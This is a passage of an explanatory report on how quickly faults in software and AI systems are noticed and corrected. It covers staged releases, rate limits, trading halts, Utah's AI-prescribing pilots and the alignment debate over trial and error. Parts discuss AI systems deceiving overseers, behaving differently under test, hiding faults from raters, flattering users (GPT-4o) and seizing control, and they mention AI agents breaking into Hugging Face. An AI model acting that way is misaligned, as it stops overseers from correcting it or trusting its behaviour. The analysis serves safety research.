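Suppose a patch has an 8% chance of causing an outage if the operator installs it untested, and each day of testing halves that chance. Waiting also leaves the system open to attack, with a risk of either 1% or 4% a day. If an outage and an attack would cost about the same, the operator should minimise the sum:

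| Days of testing | Outage risk | Total with a 1% daily attack risk | Total with a 4% daily attack risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 13% |

With slow attackers, the best choice is to test for two or three days, and the total risk is 4%. With fast attackers, the operator should test for a day at most, and the total risk doubles to 8%. At least half of that is now the risk that the operator itself causes an outage. Faster attackers therefore harm even systems they never attack, because they force operators to test less.

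How quickly to update a system depends on what it does. A hospital may worry more about an outage caused by a hurried update than about a small risk of attack, while a company that stores passwords may worry more about the attack. Retraining an AI model in a hurry may also introduce a new fault that is harder to notice than an outage. OpenAI avoided much of this risk in April 2025 by restoring an earlier version that it already knew.

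An operator can also limit access temporarily instead of either installing an untested patch or leaving a flaw exposed. Irei reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that did this in October. Like Waymo's pause, the limits gave the operators more time but made their services worse.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Fixing | First measure to limit harm |
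|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 3 days | Hours | About 24 hours for the rollback | New instructions on the third night after the rollout began |
| Waymo, from 18 May 2026 | 1 day | 20 days | 21 days | Freeway restriction after 1 day |
| Waymo, from 1 October 2026 | Unclear | Up to 41 days until California's order | No fix by 30 November | California's order |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Months | 15 days from pause to closure | Never | A stop to new purchases |
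| PHP, 2024 to 2026 | Maintainers knew for 2 years | Most of those 2 years | Months to prepare, and many servers still open on 30 October | Early fixes for large web hosts |

The periods in the table start at different kinds of events. The period for GPT-4o starts at release, for Waymo at particular incidents, and for PHP when researchers reported the bugs. PHP's period would be longer than a decade if it started when someone wrote the faulty code. Ranking the cases by total time would therefore mean little, but the slowest step in each case is easier to identify.

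Zillow's slowest step was finding out whether its price estimates were right, because it had to wait for homes to sell, and more engineers wouldn't have made them sell sooner. PHP's correction was slow at first because of a judgement that the bugs could wait, and then because of the number of people who had to act. Waymo found its fault quickly in the spring but couldn't find a lasting remedy. Faster retraining alone wouldn't have shortened any of these delays much, although it clearly helps with the safety filters described earlier.

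An operator can sometimes limit the harm from a fault long before anyone fixes it. A company can withdraw a feature without knowing what is wrong with it, if it controls every copy and people can do without the feature for a while. Neither condition holds when a web server depends on someone else's code and its owner needs the site. Some faults also cause harm faster than people can decide how to respond, as in automated trading, where losses can mount within minutes.

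### Faults that never reach the record

All these cases entered the public record because someone noticed them. A fault that nobody has noticed has no discovery date, recall or post-mortem, so averages from such records leave out the longest delays. Moderation databases likewise omit cases that nobody has noticed.

Suppose that 100 faults begin on the same day. People notice 60 of them after three days and 20 after 100 days, and the other 20 stay hidden for at least a year. Records compiled at the end of that year would contain 80 faults with an average detection delay of 27 days. With the hidden faults included, the average would be at least about 95 days. The median would be three days in both cases, so readers could not tell from it that any faults were missing.

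Records of recent faults are even more selective. Someone who compiled the same list after a month would find 60 faults, all noticed within three days. Likewise, a list made in December 2026 of faults that began that autumn can't include any that take a year to notice. Detection will therefore seem faster in recent months even if it hasn't improved. A fair comparison would give each year's faults the same time to be noticed, for example by counting only those noticed within 90 days of starting.

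Public records also leave out some very quick corrections, since few people outside a company hear about a bad change that an engineer undoes within minutes. Nobody knows whether the records are missing more of the fastest corrections or more of the slowest. The missing fast ones matter less for safety, because errors fixed that quickly usually do little damage.

What gets published also depends on the law and the company. US law required Waymo to file its recall reports, whereas OpenAI chose to explain the GPT-4o fault after widespread complaints. A company has much less reason to write about a fault that attracted no complaints. Even a prominent incident can take weeks to document. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation in August.

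These records can show that a delay of a given length is possible, and often which step caused it, but not how common such delays are. The school-bus case, for example, shows that a fix can fail for most of a year. Nobody checks all fixes with the same care, so these records can't be used to estimate what share of them fail.

A developer can partly estimate how many faults it misses by having two teams look for them independently. Suppose one team finds 30 faults and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%, which suggests that its 30 faults are about 60% of all those present. That would make the total about 50. The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But a fault that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other too, so the true number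 is probably higher.

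## Staged release, rate limits and automatic halts

A developer can limit the harm from a fault before anyone has found it. It can release a new version to a few people first, cap how fast the system may act, stop it automatically when some measurement passes a limit, or switch it to a simpler mode. These measures don't repair anything, but they reduce the harm done before a repair, which is roughly

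cases per day × share of users exposed × chance of a fault per case × days until someone stops it × harm per fault.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, a new version goes wrong in 1 of every 100,000, and people take five days to notice the problem and withdraw the version. If everyone has the new version, 500 conversations go wrong. If only 1% of users have it, 5 go wrong. If everyone has it but an automatic halt stops it within an hour of release, about 4 go wrong.

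Halving everyone's use would still leave half the failures, so rate limits do little against a fault that affects ordinary users at random. They do more against someone who has to try many times. An attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting past a filter that misses 0.3% of attacks. If an account has to wait until the next day after 20 blocked messages, 1,000 attempts take 50 days, which gives staff time to notice the pattern and update the filter. But an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in half a day.

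### Releasing to a few people first

If a fault affects a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The fault therefore needs about 3/*p* conversations for a 95% chance of appearing at least once:

| Share of conversations affected | Conversations needed | Time at 1% of 10 million a day | Time at full release |
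|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 3 days |

A full release would reveal the 1-in-100,000 fault much sooner, but the trial is safer because people don't react at once. If engineers need two days after the first bad conversation to recognise the fault and withdraw the new version, about 200 more conversations go wrong in a full release and about 2 more in the trial. The trial's advantage grows with the correction latency, and it would have none if engineers could react instantly.

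Developers won't wait 300 days to look for a fault that affects 1 in 10 million conversations, so they usually widen the release in steps. A week at 10% of users gives 7 million conversations and a 50% chance of seeing such a fault. At full release, it would occur about once a day. That rate may be acceptable if the fault is a rude answer, but if each occurrence could kill someone, the developer needs some other protection.

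### Faults that a small trial misses

The table assumes that someone recognises the fault the first time it appears. If people recognise and report only one occurrence in ten, the three-day trial has to last 30 days. A fault that nobody measures can go undetected in a trial of any length. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, got through a small trial that OpenAI judged largely by user ratings.

It's also hard to notice when a new version makes an existing problem more common. Suppose the old version gave dangerous medical advice in 1 of 100,000 conversations and the new one gives it in 2. In 300,000 conversations, the developer should expect six cases instead of three. But the old version would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so six cases are weak evidence that the new version is worse.

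Some faults depend on how many people have the new version. If a fault occurs only when two AI agents running that version interact, and agents meet at random, then in a 1% release only 1 encounter in 10,000 can trigger it. A three-day trial at that level tests for the fault about as thoroughly as 26 seconds of full release. Attackers also have less reason to study a version that few people use. And a three-day trial can't reveal harm that takes months to appear, such as Zillow's losses on homes it hadn't yet sold.

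### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading has one of the longest records of software doing harm faster than people can respond. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, described the incident in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

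Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening that day. Starting on 27 July, it installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old code, so orders for the new programme started the old code there. The old code was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares without retesting the old code, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

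Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, but this gave little protection. The orders that used the code came only when the exchange's programme opened, so Knight's exposure to the fault began all at once.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. They weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second.

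A rate limit could also have prevented most of the damage, even if nobody had foreseen this particular bug. If the software had allowed at most 100 smaller orders per customer order, the 212 customer orders could have produced no more than 21,200 instead of millions.

Knight's engineers tried to fix the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old code too. Rollback failed because Knight's earlier version contained the fault, whereas OpenAI had a sound earlier model to return to. Disconnecting the system would have been safer, but the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. If losses grew at a constant rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

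The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The firm had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a desk kept trading on test data, but its changes afterward mainly addressed that one problem. Announcing the fine, Daniel Hawke of the SEC (2013) said that firms must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

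### Pausing a whole market

An exchange can also halt trading by everyone. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the same afternoon. Part of the danger came from stop orders, which tell an exchange to sell once a price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME Group's futures exchange had a safeguard against such chains, and it automatically paused trading in the exchange's main US share index contract for five seconds to let buyers come in. The contract rose nearly 4% in the three minutes after trading resumed.

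The pause took effect without a diagnosis of the crash, which regulators took almost five months to explain. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released their main findings on 30 September, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that they traced the crash to a large trading program.

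This was a single event, and prices might have recovered without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news. A short pause gives people time to notice that a price makes no sense, but not to work out how a war or a pandemic affects a company's value.

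Later safeguards allow more time. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges also have market-wide halts, which they introduced in 1988 and revised in 2012. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops trading again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

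The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". After each reopening, prices soon became about as steady as on other days that turbulent spring.

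However, the reviewers were assessing their own rules and had no similar days without a halt for comparison. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic, so part of the calm might have come without them. The halts also did not stop prices from falling. The S&P 500 closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, including a 12% fall on 16 March.

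CME staff still had to halt the related futures by hand when they heard about each halt in share trading on a conference call, and they were about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts in those minutes. CME has since changed its limits to fit better with those for shares. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a 7% limit on overnight price moves and a two-minute pause if a contract moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

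Trading halts triggered by price moves are a poor way to stop one faulty program. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake. Its trades helped to move 75 of them by more than 5%, but only 37 of those moved by more than 10%. A 10% trigger could therefore have missed most of the 154 stocks, whereas a limit inside the firm would have covered them all.

### When traders rush to beat a halt

China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the country's main index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

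The two limits were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell had reason to do so immediately, before the second limit stopped trading again. The first two US limits are six points apart, so sellers have less reason to rush.

*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes the magnet effect, in which trading can speed up as a price nears its limit, making the price more likely to reach it. The paper reports no consensus on the effect, citing evidence for it from South Korea but also a study of US Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to turn back.

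*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the opposite of a magnet effect in intraday data. Traders became calmer as prices approached a limit, especially when prices were falling. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what happened in January 2016, because the study is about price limits on individual stocks rather than a halt of the entire market. Traders who can't sell one stock can still sell others, which a market-wide halt prevents.

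*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that trading halts and price limits were about equally good at preventing falls in a simulated market when set to the same range and time. It says any advantage of halts is limited to individual stocks that fall because of mistaken orders, and cites work suggesting that halts tied to an index can cause a sharp fall.

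The magnet effect is hard to measure because prices near a limit are usually already moving fast. Bad news could speed up selling there even without the limit. Still, China's experience is a reason to expect people to respond to a halt they can see coming. An AI service that shuts down after a known number of suspicious requests has a related weakness, because an attacker could send those requests to cut off everyone else.

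### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The company set out three stages (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 more patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human.

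To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. As with the FDA's advance approval of software changes, the company knows beforehand what results it needs.

The requirement of no serious adverse events can rule out only fairly common harms. By the 3/*p* rule, no such events among 100 patients is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, and none among 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. A serious reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 39% chance of appearing among 500 patients, and one that affects 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Nolla had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Those tests could reveal rarer errors of judgement, but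 not side effects, which appear only when patients use a treatment.

The 95% requirement works better, since disagreements are more common. If each of the 100 patients gets one prescription, a system whose true rate of agreement with physicians is 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and one at 93% would pass about 29% of the time. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the company's claim that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A system at exactly 96% would still fail about one time in five.

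An agreement rate also doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. Another Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, grades each disagreement by medical risk. After about three months, the reported cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

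In Nolla's last stage, physicians review 10% of prescriptions each month, according to ABC News, though ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly checks. Weekly checks would shorten the wait for review, but with a 10% sample physicians would still miss about nine mistakes in ten. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians review 100. At that rate, they would need about four and a half months, or 446 reviewed cases, to notice that disagreements had doubled from 5% to 10%. If a mistake occurs in 1 of 1,000 prescriptions, the system would have to issue 30,000 prescriptions, over two and a half years, before physicians had a 95% chance of reviewing even one example. By then about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription. The review of side effects would catch some mistakes sooner, but not a treatment that simply doesn't work.

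Much of the pilot's safety therefore comes from its narrow scope. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. Most mistakes would probably be reversible, though mistaking a skin cancer for acne might not be. The same review schedule would protect patients much less from a drug that can cause a fatal reaction in 1 in 5,000 of them.

In Doctronic's pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined because a physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first stage, when the physician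 can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient, but it doesn't apply once physicians start reviewing prescriptions after they go to the pharmacy.

### The cost of stopping

People who depend on a system can suffer when it stops. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped most of CME's trading for hours. ThinkAdvisor's *CME Restarts Most Operations After Hours Long Outage* (2025) reports that prices were steady afterwards, but trading was already quiet because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Oklahoma Farm Report's *What Happened When the CME Went Down* (2025) reports that many farmers and grain merchants still wondered whether the first hour of corn and soybean trading after the outage was normal. On a busier day, a trader unable to sell for several hours could have lost a lot of money.

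False alarms make automatic halts disruptive. The company in the earlier example, which tracks 50 error rates, gets a false alarm every two days. Staff can investigate that many, but few customers would accept a service that shut down that often. If the company raised its thresholds enough to allow only one mistaken halt in ten years, it would take about eight days instead of four and a half to notice a rise in errors from 5% to 10%. A jump to 50% would still trigger a halt after about 20 cases. Automatic halts are therefore best reserved for large, sudden faults, while people investigate smaller ones.

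A fallback mode makes it easier to justify a halt. Suppose an uncorrected fault would do 100 units of harm and shutting down the service would do 50. Halting is then worthwhile only if the alarm is more than 50% likely to be real. If a simpler mode preserves four-fifths of the service's value, halting does only 10 units of harm and is worthwhile if the alarm is more than 10% likely to be real. Waymo did something similar when it took its cars off freeways but kept them running on city streets.

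The fallback has to work when it is needed. Knight's engineers in effect fell back on code that nobody had tested for years. A fallback that relies on people also needs enough of them. Nolla's physicians could probably take over if the AI stopped while it had a few hundred patients. If it had 100,000, many patients would have to wait, and the company and the state would be more reluctant to stop the AI.

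## Arguments over whether trial and error can work for advanced AI

Staged releases and automatic halts give people time to find and fix faults. Researchers disagree about whether that will be enough once AI systems are much more capable. Most of these researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Much of the debate concerns an essay by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks trial and error will almost certainly fail.

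### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth describes most engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. If that is enough to align AI, he argues, humanity probably survives, because people can usually fix the problems they see. He concludes that the danger lies mostly in situations where this loop breaks, and that anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

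Trial and error could fail if AI improves so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right on the first try. It could also fail if a system behaves well to deceive its overseers, so that testing it reveals nothing. Wentworth considers these the best-known dangers but not the most robust ones. Even if AI improved slowly and never schemed, people could still fail to see its faults.

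Wentworth compares one cause of this to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers write software that fails without reporting an error, and customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, has the same effect. It fixes some problems, but it also rewards answers whose problems the raters overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful.

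Suppose a model has 100 faults, and raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 62 of those 80 and changes another 10 so that raters miss them. The model now has 38 faults, but 30 of them are hidden, up from 20. If only hidden faults can lead to disaster, the model has become more dangerous even though it looks much safer.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works and the plans spread, but the generator can easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have explained this if anyone had asked. It could also suggest questions to ask, but people might be unable to judge the answers. If a medieval lord watched an enemy make gunpowder, one adviser might tell him the powder would explode, and another that the ritual let the enemy see from afar. The lord would know too little chemistry to tell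 who was right. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use.

His last reason comes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Trial and error can reveal how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. If developers keep optimising what they can measure, those measurements may gradually become a worse guide to what they care about.

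A sudden jump leaves too little time for correction. Hidden faults and bad measurements instead keep anyone from noticing that something needs correcting, so retraining the model every hour would work no better than retraining it every month.

### Partial success and practice attempts

One critic replied that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or broken, when it could work to varying degrees. On this view, there is some level of safety above which humanity survives, and RLHF could help reach that level even if it hides some problems. Finding failures early could also lead researchers to better methods.

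Wentworth answered that ordinary business already deals with visible problems, because customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and companies train the faults away. More research on such methods would matter only if ordinary correction fell just short of what was needed, which he thinks very unlikely. That is a judgement about how hard alignment is. His examples make it plausible but don't establish it, because they show ways trial and error can fail, not how often it would.

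GPT-4o's flattery supports both sides. Training on users' ratings made the model worse in a way that many users rewarded, as Wentworth would expect. But other users complained, and OpenAI recognised the fault within about three days. A model with a similar fault that nobody found unpleasant might still be in use.

Another commenter argued that the real difficulty is an irreversible catastrophe, whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and Wentworth agreed. The outcome then depends on how many corrections people can make before the first failure they can't undo. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks. At that pace, two years would allow about ten corrections and six months only two. If each correction removed a third of the remaining serious faults, about 2% would be left after ten corrections and 44% after two. More capable models would probably introduce new faults in the meantime, so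 the real figures would be higher.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible. But unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks they can learn from experiments before then.

Researchers can already build small models that show particular alignment failures, and they can test methods for understanding what happens inside a model. Christiano thinks they can study deception this way too. The analogy with sandbags is weakest for deception, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

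Christiano is more worried about institutions. A company can build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force it to solve the problem in time. Companies may ignore clear warnings from experiments, or people may interpret the results differently. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, but the scientific one only somewhat harder.

### Where trial and error might succeed

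Max Harms considers a more favourable case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He thinks careful iteration towards a safe, powerful AI would probably fail but, unlike Wentworth, he is not sure that it would.

He imagines an AI about as capable as a very intelligent person, with thousands of copies running. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. But their training examples contained mistakes, and the AI may behave badly in unfamiliar situations. The developers read its reasoning, study its internal workings, set traps for it and control how many copies run. They then try to improve it step by step until it is reliably corrigible.

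Harms sorts Wentworth's reasons for failure into three groups and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project. He gives 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility requires. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

He describes this as thinking out loud, and the answer depends heavily on the guesses. Halving all three risks would raise the chance of success to 43%. Even with the original guesses, the chance could be as high as 30% if the same projects tended to have all three problems. The estimate is more useful for finding where people disagree than for forecasting.

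In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth objects that training can reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for faults, but not for actually doing so. Harms compares this to teaching algebra, where each harder test a student passes is some evidence of understanding, even though the teacher never sees inside the student's head. Wentworth replies that people who measure an easy substitute often misunderstand how it relates to what they care about, so a good result may not be even weak evidence of success.

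A test probably reveals less about a model if developers have trained the model on it. A separate test for flattery would have been better evidence about GPT-4o than user ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train it. But if developers keep changing a model until it passes the separate test, that test gradually becomes a training target too.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano describes when retraining after mistakes would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

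His formal version has a system that makes *T* decisions in a row. *U*ₜ(*y*) is the expected value of everything that follows if the system chooses *y* at step *t* and is aligned from then on. No two choices at any step differ in this value by more than ρ, so ρ is the most that one bad decision can cost. The latency *k* is the number of steps developers need to learn from data, so the model that decides at step *t* + *k* can use everything up to step *t*. The goal is to end up within order

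ρ*k*√*T*

of the total value that an aligned model would have achieved. The product ρ*k* is the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it.

Online learning, which keeps updating a model as new data arrive, can meet this goal because the total shortfall is exactly the sum of the shortfalls at each step, and regret bounds limit sums of this kind. If the system makes a poor choice at step 1, the shortfall is the difference in *U*₁ between the aligned choice and the actual one. Step 2 starts from the world that the first choice left behind, so its shortfall adds to the first without overlapping it.

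This also means that developers don't have to foresee every new situation. When the world changes, the system performs badly until retraining adapts it. Its bad decisions in the meantime do little harm in total because each one does little harm.

For example, suppose each day is one step, retraining takes a day, and the hidden constant is 1. If a customer-service chatbot's worst day would cost its company $10,000 more than its best, the bound over 100 days is $100,000, or $1,000 a day. Over 10,000 days it is $1 million, or $100 a day. But if one bad day could destroy a tenth of everything the company owns, the bound over 100 days equals everything it owns, so the guarantee doesn't rule out losing it all.

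Christiano acknowledges gaps in his argument. The proof covers convex losses and comparison with a fixed model, and he expects, but hasn't proved, that something similar holds for neural networks. The argument also assumes that someone can measure how good each decision was, including effects that may take years to appear. If the measure is bad, retraining every day makes the system better at the wrong thing. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate the problem of finding a good measure, so his argument doesn't answer Wentworth's objection about measurement.

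The setting excludes catastrophes, such as an AI system corrupting its own training or seizing control of resources before anyone can retrain it. It also excludes a single fatal error by a medical system. Serious harm is still possible within the setting. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still make that world much worse if people didn't understand the individual steps.

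### Leaving the low-stakes setting without changing the AI

The damage one mistake can do and the time needed to correct it both depend on more than the model, so a task can become high-stakes even if the AI does not change.

Suppose an AI system checks new software for security flaws and occasionally misses one, which people find and fix 20 days after release. If attackers need 63 days to exploit a flaw, roughly the average for 2018 and 2019, the fix arrives 43 days before they can break in. If they need five days, as in 2023, they have 15 days to break in before the fix. The system misses as many flaws as before and people fix them just as quickly, but attackers now have time to steal and publish medical records, which a later fix can't undo.

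The stakes also rise when people rely on a system more. An AI that drafts payments for a clerk to approve may be low-stakes, but it might not be once the clerk stops reading the drafts. Safeguards can lower the stakes. Backups make deleted files recoverable, and a one-day hold on large transfers lets a bank cancel a fraudulent payment. A developer who relies on the low-stakes assumption therefore has to keep checking that it holds after deployment, even if the model never changes.

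### Decades of change in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the world to change far faster once AI can do the work of human researchers. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so total research effort would grow much faster once AI does as much research as people do.

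"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calculates that, allowing for diminishing returns, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of technological progress in that decade. Its conservative scenario has research effort growing about ten-million-fold. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow progress, and it still concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

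People would not speed up to match faster technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They conclude there wouldn't be time for slow trial and error. The EU took about 39 months to pass the AI Act. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would advance as much in that time as it now does in about 32 years.

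The acceleration would be uneven, and this could hinder correction more than the average speed. AI might help attackers invent new methods and defenders write filters ten times as fast, but it wouldn't make borrowers default sooner or long-term side effects appear earlier. Correction would fall furthest behind where AI speeds up change but the evidence of a mistake still depends on slow events in people's lives.

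*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes much slower change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly without escaping human control. A review in Jotwell explains the paper's distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and recommends that policymakers improve resilience and promote diffusion.

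If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, it would work like a very long staged release, giving institutions many chances to find faults while relatively few people depend on a system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, since a slow transformation can still be different in kind. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", although Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't mean mundane or predictable. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people will have time to adapt.

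### What the evidence from 2026 supports

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
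|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, median) | September 2026 |
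| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the actual 40.7%, but that the same survey was 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. Very aggressive forecasts have somewhat overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%.

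These results favour MacAskill and Moorhouse on how quickly AI's abilities grow. The lack of large economic effects is only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because Todd, who expected rapid progress, also predicted it.

Software companies provide more informative evidence. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies. They were releasing software moderately faster than before, but he saw no huge increase in output and no clear improvement for users. People still decide what to build and do the work that nobody can specify as a task. He expects the same pattern when AI automates most tasks in other kinds of office work. So far this suggests that faster AI doesn't automatically speed up everything around it.

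Both sides allow for the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes an exception to his view for discontinuities such as this. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI research on software would produce such accelerating progress, though their forecast of a century's progress in a decade doesn't depend on it.

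The average speed of adoption is also a poor guide to how quickly a particular system must be corrected. A fraudster can start using a new tool the day it comes out, even if law firms may take ten years to adopt it, and a bank's fraud detector has to keep up with the fastest fraudsters it faces. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more reassuring about new rules for ordinary users than about defences against attackers.

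### Systems that keep learning after release

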